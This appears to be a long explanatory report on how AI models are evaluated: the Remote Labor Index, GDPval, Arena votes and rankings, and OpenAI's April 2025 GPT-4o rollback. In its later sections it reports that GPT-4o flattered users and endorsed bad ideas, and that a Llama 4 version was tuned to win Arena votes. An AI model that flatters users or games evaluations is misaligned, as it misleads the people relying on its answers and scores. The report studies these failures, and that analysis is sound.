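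To measure the automation rate, an evaluator inspects an agent's work beside the professional's and gives it one of three scores:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the professional's work, or its quality is much lower, so a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's.

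The automation rate is the share of projects where most evaluators give a 2 or a 3. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that design work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

For the Elo score, evaluators compare the work of two agents, using the professional's work as a guide. They judge which agent came closer to something a client would accept and whose work is better overall. Only the first judgment counts if either agent failed the project, and only the second counts if both succeeded. An attractive animation missing half the requested scenes should therefore lose to a plainer one missing only the last scene.

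The researchers fit a Bradley–Terry model to these verdicts and to the agents' results against the professionals. They treat the professionals as a single competitor and fix its score at 1,000.

### Progress among agents that nearly always failed

The table shows the results from October 2025. The last column converts each agent's Elo score into its expected win rate against the professionals.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Elo score | Rate implied by Elo |
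|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5, typed commands | 4 | 1.7% | 436 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5, mouse and screen | 2 | 0.8% | 431 | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 | 3.3% |

Many of the failures were glaring. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and about 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files. The automation rates are so low that they barely distinguish the agents. Elo scores distinguish them better, because an agent can win a comparison by failing less badly. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro means it should win about 64% of their comparisons. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as steady progress.

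ChatGPT agent had a higher Elo score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a lower automation rate. This is the kind of split sought in earlier sections, but it is based on only eight successes. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives the automation rates as 1.25% and 2.08%, or 3 and 5 projects out of 240. If the two agents were equally capable, eight successes would divide at least that unevenly about 73% of the time.

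The Elo gap is just as fragile. A 13-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons. The typical pair of agents was compared on 25 projects, so each agent had roughly 150 comparisons with the others. With that many comparisons, chance could move an agent's win rate by several percentage points.

The automation rate also counts cheap and expensive projects equally. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. That is about half its automation rate, because it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

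### The two scores do not quite match

Mazeika and colleagues call the two measures "fully compatible" because the automation rate is the chance that an agent wins or ties against the professional under the same standards. But Manus's Elo score of 509 implies a 5.6% chance, more than twice the 2.5% that evaluators observed. The 2.5% rate alone would give Manus an Elo score of about 364.

Ties make the mismatch slightly worse, because the automation rate counts a tie with the professional as a full success, while the Elo calculation counts it as half a win. If some of Manus's six successes were ties, the result that went into its Elo score was below 2.5%.

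Chance could explain much of the gap for Manus taken alone, since 6 successes in 240 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 5.4%. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole table, because all seven agents succeeded less often than their Elo scores imply. They averaged 1.6%, compared with an implied 4.1%.

A poor fit between the Bradley–Terry model and the agents can't explain the gap by itself either. A standard fit adjusts the scores until each competitor's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If the predictions were too high for some agents, they would have to be too low for others. Something else in the calculation must have pulled the agents' scores towards the professionals'.

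One possible explanation is a penalty on extreme scores, which some standard software adds by default. Mazeika and colleagues don't mention a penalty. If the software applied one, it could have had a large effect, because they averaged each pair's results into a single figure before fitting the model, which left few data points to outweigh it.

Whatever the cause, the Elo scores are useful for ranking the agents but exaggerate how often they matched a professional. The automation rate is a better measure of how often an agent's work was good enough.

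### Agreement is easy when almost everything fails

Pairs of evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time when they scored an agent against a professional, but only 56.9% of the time when they compared two agents. The first figure is close to what chance could produce, since two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time.

The researchers therefore needed other evidence that evaluators could recognise the rare successes. They checked every deliverable that evaluators had passed, to catch any bad work passed by mistake. Two of the researchers also re-examined work from 50 random projects, looking for good work that evaluators had wrongly failed, and found none.

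With a sample of 50, this shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 5.8%. But if evaluators had wrongly failed 5.8% of the Manus work they rejected, its true automation rate would be about 8%, not 2.5%. The real error rate was probably much lower, because most failures were easy to spot.

When comparing two agents, evaluators could choose either one or a tie, so random answers would agree about a third of the time. Evaluators picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, compared with 22% for random answers. Most disagreements were therefore between a tie and a winner. Frequent ties would also keep opposite verdicts rare, so the 5.9% figure doesn't prove that evaluators could reliably tell close competitors apart.

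Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as agents improve and their mistakes become harder to find. High agreement would then be more informative, because evaluators would agree less often by chance. If an agent passed 41% of projects, evaluators who passed projects at random at that rate would agree only about 52% of the time.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Agents have since reached that level. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported automation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

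Better tools contributed to the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) argued in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first tests had probably understated what the models could do, because agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit rose from $30 per project in 2025 to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

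Fable 5's result also changed slightly after publication, from 16.1% to 15.8%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The first figure would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects. The later figure corresponds to 38 successes out of 240.

The July results, Scale Labs' leaderboard and Anthropic's table all omit Elo scores for these models, so readers cannot check whether the agents that gained most in comparisons also gained most in automation rate.

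New Elo scores could also depend more on the quality of completed work. In October 2025, no two agents could both have succeeded on more than 5 projects, so nearly every comparison depended on which agent came closer to completing the work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 could both succeed on as many as 21% of projects, and the agent with the higher-quality work would win those comparisons.

In one example from the Center for AI Safety, a client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier AI models but still not good enough, with crude prongs holding the stone. The Center judged that none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it displayed would pass as finished work.

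The Remote Labor Index also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge's pass mark until the results for four older models matched the human evaluators' figure of 3.3%, then used the judge on newer models.

| Model | Automation rate from people | Automation rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but overstated the new models' success by two to three times. It could not reliably operate the software needed to inspect the work. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it built was crude and had no textures. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to see this.

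### A professional's work as the pass mark

To score an agent for the automation rate, an evaluator compares its work with a professional's. The result also shows whether the agent's work is good enough, because the researchers had already established that a client would accept the professional's. The rate doesn't depend on which other agents took the test, so adding a very weak agent would leave Manus's 2.5% unchanged.

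The three-point scale has no clear place for work that is worse than the professional's but still acceptable. A score of 1 is for work that a client would reject, while a 2 requires work as good as the professional's. If evaluators give a 1 to acceptable but weaker work, the automation rate understates how often a client would accept the agent's work.

The pass mark also depends on the quality of each professional's work. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to forgive minor flaws and omissions in an agent's work if the professional's work had similar ones. This is fair to the agent, but a careless professional lowers the standard for that project. If the researchers had hired better freelancers, every agent's automation rate might have been lower for the same work.

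OpenAI's *GDPval* also uses a professional's work as the reference, but its experts only rank the deliverables and don't separately decide whether a client would accept them. The experts don't know which work came from a person, unlike the evaluators in the Remote Labor Index. However, Patwardhan and colleagues report that style sometimes revealed a model, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agreed on 71% of verdicts.

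The same model can do very differently against the two sets of professionals. Brand and Burnham give GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, a 71% share of wins and ties on *GDPval*. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, GPT-5.2 at medium effort has an automation rate of 2.5%. The effort settings account for some of the difference, but so does the work. *GDPval* is mostly research and writing that takes a professional about 7 hours, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video and 3D models, and its projects take 29 hours on average. A comparison with professionals is therefore meaningful only for the kind of work tested.

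How ties are counted matters too. GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger version, won 60% of its *GDPval* comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. The Pro version is ahead by 10 points if only wins count and by 3 if ties count as well.

### How bad was the losing work?

About 29% of experts' grades for GPT-5's losing work on *GDPval* were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", which means the work was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 failed to win 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic losses were less than 2% of all its work.

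These grades can change estimates of how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time experts would save if they tried GPT-5 once on each task, reviewed the result and did the task themselves when it wasn't good enough. On average, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's work. The researchers used GPT-5's win rate of 39% as the chance that its work would be good enough, so experts would have to do 61% of the tasks themselves. They would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without GPT-5.

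But the severity grades suggest that about 71% of the losing work was usable. If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic work, they would redo about 18% of all tasks and finish about 2.2 times as fast. This figure is rough because it assumes that all the winning work was usable. It also ignores the harm from a catastrophic mistake that a reviewer misses, a limitation Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge in their own estimate.

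### Scales without a professional

Some evaluators use similar tasks but leave out the professional's work. When Brand and Burnham discussed GDPval-AA, an automated version of *GDPval* from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, its AI judge compared models only with one another, so the results couldn't show how often any of them matched a professional. Version 2.1 anchors its scale by setting an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

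Artificial Analysis also runs a test of office work, described in its *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. AI judges check each deliverable against a rubric, then compare deliverables from different models on analysis and presentation. The Elo score combines the rubric, analysis and presentation results, with GPT-5.5 fixed at 1,000. Anthropic's table gives both the rubric results and the Elo scores.

| Model | Rubric pass rate | Elo score |
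|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Opus 5.5 has a higher Elo score than Fable 5.2 but a lower pass rate. The Elo difference is small, and the two models' margins of error overlap on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. The contrast between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon is much clearer. Gemini's pass rate is only slightly higher, yet Opus leads by 189 Elo points. Most of that lead must come from the comparisons of analysis and presentation.

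Better analysis helps a client, and better presentation may too, so the lead could reflect a real advantage that the rubric misses. But an Elo score of 1,800 only places Opus 5.5 far above GPT-5.5, and doesn't show how often a client would accept the work. The pass rate doesn't show this either, because a deliverable can pass most of its checks and still contain an error that makes it unusable.

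## Chatbot Arena and the vote that both answers are bad

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, publishes the best-known ranking of language models by human preference. Xu and colleagues used votes from the site to compare references. Visitors can vote that both answers are bad, which judges the answers' quality as well as how they compare, but the ranking method counts that vote as a draw.

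### How a vote becomes a score

A visitor types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote that A is better, that B is better, that they tie, or that both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, according to its *FAQ*.

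The basic Bradley–Terry formula only covers wins and losses, so Arena has to convert votes for "tie" and "both are bad". A user in the online discussion *Human level representation?* quotes rating code that gives each model half a win for either vote. The table applies this rule to two invented sets of 100 votes.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 40 | 40 |
| B is better | 20 | 20 |
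| Tie | 40 | 0 |
| Both are bad | 0 | 40 |
| A's wins, with draws as half | 60 | 60 |
| A's lead in Elo points | 70 | 70 |

In the first set, visitors may have liked nearly every answer. In the second, they rejected both answers to 40 of the 100 requests. The formula receives the same totals, 60 wins for A and 40 for B, so A's lead is 70 points in both sets.

A both-bad vote can raise the score of a model whose answer the visitor rejected. If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should average 0.64 wins per comparison under the formula. A both-bad vote counts as a draw, which gives A only 0.5 wins, so A's score falls and B's rises.

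The original votes still contain the lost information. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a public dataset that records ties and both-bad votes separately. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* codes a tie as 0.5 and a both-bad vote as 0, the same as a loss. In the online discussion, the user suggested counting a both-bad vote as a win for a human over both models, much as Rho and Lee treat rejection as an extra competitor.

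Even a separate count of both-bad votes would miss many poor answers. A write-up by AI Engineer (2026) of a talk by Arena's Peter Gostev describes two jokes, one less bad than the other but neither worth using. A vote for the less bad joke counts as a win and leaves no record that both were poor. The share of both-bad votes is therefore a minimum estimate of how many answers visitors found unacceptable.

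According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons since March 2026. In May it began counting votes from these comparisons, but only when the visitor chose a winner, so a judgment that both answers are bad doesn't count.

### What a draw can mean

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a draw is evidence that two models are about equally strong. They used about 160,000 Arena votes from ordinary chats, web searches and conversations about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were draws.

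The researchers went through the votes in order, using the current scores to predict each result and then updating the scores. They repeated the test, still predicting draws but not updating the scores after them. Accuracy improved by an average of 3.0% with Elo and 1.1% with Bradley–Terry. These are relative gains, and the absolute gains are small. With Elo on the search votes, for example, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the improvement came from ignoring draws.

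To find out what draws reflect, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 requests from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on requests rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. How close the two models were in strength mattered much less. Only the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps between the models' scores had noticeably fewer draws, by 4% to 11%.

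On a very easy question, both models are likely to give a good answer, so a draw is weak evidence about their relative strength. But above the lowest difficulty rating, difficulty had no clear effect on how often draws occurred. This may be because the researchers counted both ties and both-bad votes as draws. If harder requests produce fewer ties but more both-bad votes, the two effects would partly cancel out. In Chen and colleagues' data, both-bad votes made up 14.7% of votes on easy English requests without follow-up questions, compared with 17.2% on all English requests.

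### Better models and stricter voters

Chen and colleagues studied about 1.8 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters called both answers bad in 17.0% of them and chose an ordinary tie in 18.7%. The average score of the models on the site rose by 245 points over that period. A typical model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first, counting draws as half wins. Yet both-bad votes made up 19.4% of the total in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

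A rising top score is good evidence that models are improving relative to older ones. LMArena keeps one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points so that scores from different months are comparable. A new model with 1,514 points should win about ten out of eleven comparisons with Mixtral. But no particular score means that a model's answers are acceptable, and visitors' standards may rise along with the scores.

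To see whether visitors' standards had risen, Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes comparing models that had not changed, such as dated versions and models with published weights. For the same pair of models, the share of both-bad votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that visitors had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

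When visitors chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no upward or downward trend. So visitors' absolute judgments of these models got worse while the models' standing relative to each other stayed the same.

Harder requests explain little of the change. Adjusting for language, difficulty and type of request only reduced the monthly rise from 1.71 to 1.63 points. A change in who was voting doesn't fully explain it either, because the rise was 1.90 points a month among voters tracked for at least a month. Newcomers were also stricter from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived.

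The researchers conclude that people became pickier, either because they expected more or because they noticed more mistakes. Their data didn't include the text of the requests or answers, so they couldn't check whether people judged identical answers more harshly. They also couldn't prove that better models caused the change, because average model quality closely tracked the date. But the old speech systems that Cooper and Yamagishi describe did get lower ratings when people rated them alongside modern ones.

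A developer could easily mistake this change for a decline in its own model. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 showed a significant rise in both-bad votes. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from comparisons that did not involve it, then subtracted that change from the model's results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction makes it easier to tell whether a model has changed, but the original figure is a better measure of whether people are satisfied now.

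Arena's *March 2026* (2026) mentions its analysis of both-bad votes since 2023 among the top 25 models. The list of top models changes, so a fall in their both-bad rate would understate how much they had improved if voters also became stricter.

### Where the scores mispredict direct votes

The scores can also be wrong about how often one model beats another. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this among closely related models. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 comparisons with the smaller Llama 3 8B, leaving out draws, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Yi-large-preview won 65% of 229 comparisons with yi-large, although their scores implied 55%.

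Bakshi and colleagues measured the error by adding a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score)

The multiplier k is fixed at 1 for unrelated models. Its estimated value is 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

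A likely reason is that related models give similar answers, so the few remaining differences decide the vote. With unrelated models, differences in style and approach make the result less predictable. Votes between versions also end in a draw more often, 44% of the time compared with 35% for unrelated models. Counting draws as half wins, as Arena does, lowers the estimate for versions from 1.37 to 1.19.

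Correcting the error hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. Models move by 2.2 points on average, and none moves by more than 8. The error matters more to a developer deciding whether a new version is better than the last. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 votes comparing the two versions directly would give the win rate to within about 3 percentage points, while votes against other models would leave an error of about 2.5 percentage points however many were collected.

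### Private testing and Llama 4

A company can also improve its ranking by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena allowed this, and that Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

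Chance affects every score, so the highest of several scores is likely to be too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. They did overlap, but the researchers had shown how a company could benefit from this random variation. With margins of about 21 points, a company that always published the higher of two identical copies' scores would gain about 6 points on average.

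The size of the advantage is also in dispute. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation, and their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for.

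New votes will correct a lucky score, but they won't remove an advantage that comes from writing answers voters like. LMArena sees this as a benefit of testing, because it helps companies find their best models. Whether it benefits users depends on how well the votes reflect what users need.

In a training experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra data had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained on the Arena website.

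Singh and colleagues also warn that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the public one. Surge AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, describes how Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard. When someone asked it the time, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial interest in criticising public votes, and people often disagree about similar answers, so this figure alone doesn't show that the voters were careless.

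In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until they had received enough votes after release. This deals with lucky scores, while a separate adjustment deals with style. Bakshi and colleagues explain that Arena's style control adds length and formatting to the ranking formula. In simplified form:

log-odds that A beats B = A's score − B's score + b × (A's style − B's style)

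The computer estimates b and the models' scores together from the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, b accounts for that advantage and the scores of long-winded models fall. But the formula treats padding and useful detail alike, so it may also penalise a model for being thorough. In August 2025, Arena stopped using the formula by default on its search leaderboard because style affected those votes differently.

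### An agent score that gave no credit for avoiding mistakes

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by how they behave in real sessions. One of its measures, steerability, does not compare two answers, but until 30 September it could still favour the worse agent. It only measured whether an agent fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it, so an agent that got everything right the first time earned no credit.

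Suppose one agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 18 of them immediately, while another makes 2 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 1. The old method would score the first agent at 90% and the second at 50%, although the first needed ten times as many corrections. Arena noticed that the newest models needed fewer corrections than others but got no credit for this in their scores.

The new method counts every turn that Arena can judge, including those that needed no correction, and penalises repeated corrections more than a single correction that the agent acts on at once. On 12 October, Arena fixed a similar fault in its measure of how well agents use typed commands. The old version covered only sessions in which a command had failed and counted the turns the agent took to recover. The new one measures failures per command, so an agent now gets credit for a session without failures.

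## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after a trial in which users seemed to like the new version. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because ChatGPT had become too sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". This example comes from a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

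### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, described the checks that an update goes through. OpenAI first runs offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts to test personality and skills such as maths and coding. Expert testers talk to the model, and safety evaluations test mostly for direct harm that a malicious user could do. If the model seems to be an improvement, a small number of users try it in an A/B test, which compares versions in ordinary use.

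The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested users liked it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of formal testing, but the warning would then have been clearer than OpenAI's statement suggests.

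OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' doubts and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately. Late on Sunday, the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

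The previous version, which OpenAI restored, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that these included the restored one. Restoring an even older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### What the user trial measured

OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Each click is an absolute rating with only two values, while the preferences are pairwise. Patterns of use are neither ratings nor comparisons, since people may return to a chatbot for many reasons.

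OpenAI did not publish separate results for the three measures. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily, but the article gives no win rate. The published evidence therefore doesn't show how much comparisons alone misled the company. It also doesn't show that users' comparisons disagreed with their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

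Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have helped cause the problem. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said that newer training data and changes to memory may also have contributed. It did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

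In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) explains that a standard reward model learns from pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, while a model that predicts thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings has to learn from single responses. So if OpenAI's diagnosis is right, a reward built from absolute ratings probably increased the flattery, and replacing comparisons with ratings would not have fixed the problem.

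*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how another developer repeatedly improved a commercial chatbot and found that thumbs-up clicks were a poor training target. A model that predicted these clicks gave win rates similar to those from the developer's preference model. But when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users often waited for the final answer before giving a thumbs-up, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, and this led the predictor to reward flattery. The developer kept the predictor's scores as one factor in ranking candidate responses but did not train directly on them.

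It is less clear why users in the trial liked a version that so many people complained about. The loudest critics may not have been typical users. Praise may also please someone in one response but become tiresome over several days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, supports the second explanation. It says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

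### User approval and a written standard

The clearest conflict was between what users approved of and what OpenAI had said it wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a response could please a user and still go against the spec.

Suppose 100 users each ask about a business plan, and 40 of the plans are bad. The old version criticises the bad plans, while the new one praises every plan. The 60 users with good plans would give either version a thumbs-up. Of the 40 with bad plans, 10 value honest criticism and 30 prefer praise.

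| Result for 100 plans | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from users | 70 | 90 |
| Side-by-side wins, with 60 ties | 10 | 30 |
| Responses that meet a rule against false praise | 100 | 60 |

The new version does better on both the absolute rating and the comparison, but it breaks the rule 40 times. A trained rater who knew the rule could have found the problem by either method. If asked which response followed the rule better, the rater would choose the old version for all 40 plans that broke it.

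The method would still matter for deciding whether the better version was good enough. Comparing the April update with the previous version could have shown that the update was more sycophantic, but not that the previous version was also too sycophantic.

The choice of rater matters too. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the request also judges the response. A rater has less reason to enjoy praise for a stranger's business plan than for their own.

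### Experiments with flattering responses

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether people favour sycophantic responses. It studied a form of sycophancy in which a model endorses the user's actions or self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what they wrote.

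The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a personal dispute based on a post from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read either a response that endorsed the writer's behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

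In all three experiments, people who received the sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25%. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Yet they rated the responses higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a difference in rated quality of about 9% in each.

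Each participant saw only one kind of response, so flattery raised absolute ratings without any comparison. Some people who read the endorsement may not have realised that a reasonable outsider would disagree. Seeing both responses could have made this obvious, much as Hsee's students could tell that one dictionary had twice as many entries when they saw both.

But people also tended to choose a sycophantic chatbot when they had tried the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance.

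People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. These reasons suggest that people were not simply mistaking flattery for good advice. A developer who saw only the 54.6% figure could not tell which of these qualities people had based their choices on.

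*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared people's opinions of four versions of a chatbot with the versions' scores on standard tests. All four used GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no added personality, and the other three had different system prompts. The "objective" prompt told the chatbot to put accuracy first and disagree politely when necessary, while the other two asked for mild and strong sycophancy. The table gives results for three of the versions, including how often each was correct after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed it to accept another answer.

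| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Each participant used only one of four versions. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The objective version was the most accurate of the four in separate tests, which did not use these conversations.

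Adding sycophancy to the baseline did not significantly increase ratings. With only about 50 people using each version in each study, the researchers could easily have missed a modest increase. The baseline also already agreed with users most of the time, so people may not have wanted much more agreement.

Very obvious flattery can also put people off. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested responses that ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Perceived warmth was highest at the middle level, where the AI supported the user but kept its analysis balanced. In most conditions, warmth fell when the responses became openly sycophantic. Experiments with only two levels, such as those by Cheng and colleagues, would miss this peak. The drop in warmth may help explain the complaints in April 2025, if the update had gone past the level that many users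 liked.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgments, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". OpenAI's system cards, which are its published safety documents, describe models it has released, so they can't show whether this promise has ever stopped a launch.

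When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages that might provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's faster model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI also checked random samples of responses from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

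These measurements are absolute and use a relevant criterion, and the A/B tests now measured the model's behaviour as well as its popularity. But the card does not explain what a score of 0.052 means or how much sycophancy would be acceptable. It shows a large improvement over GPT-4o, which was a weak baseline.

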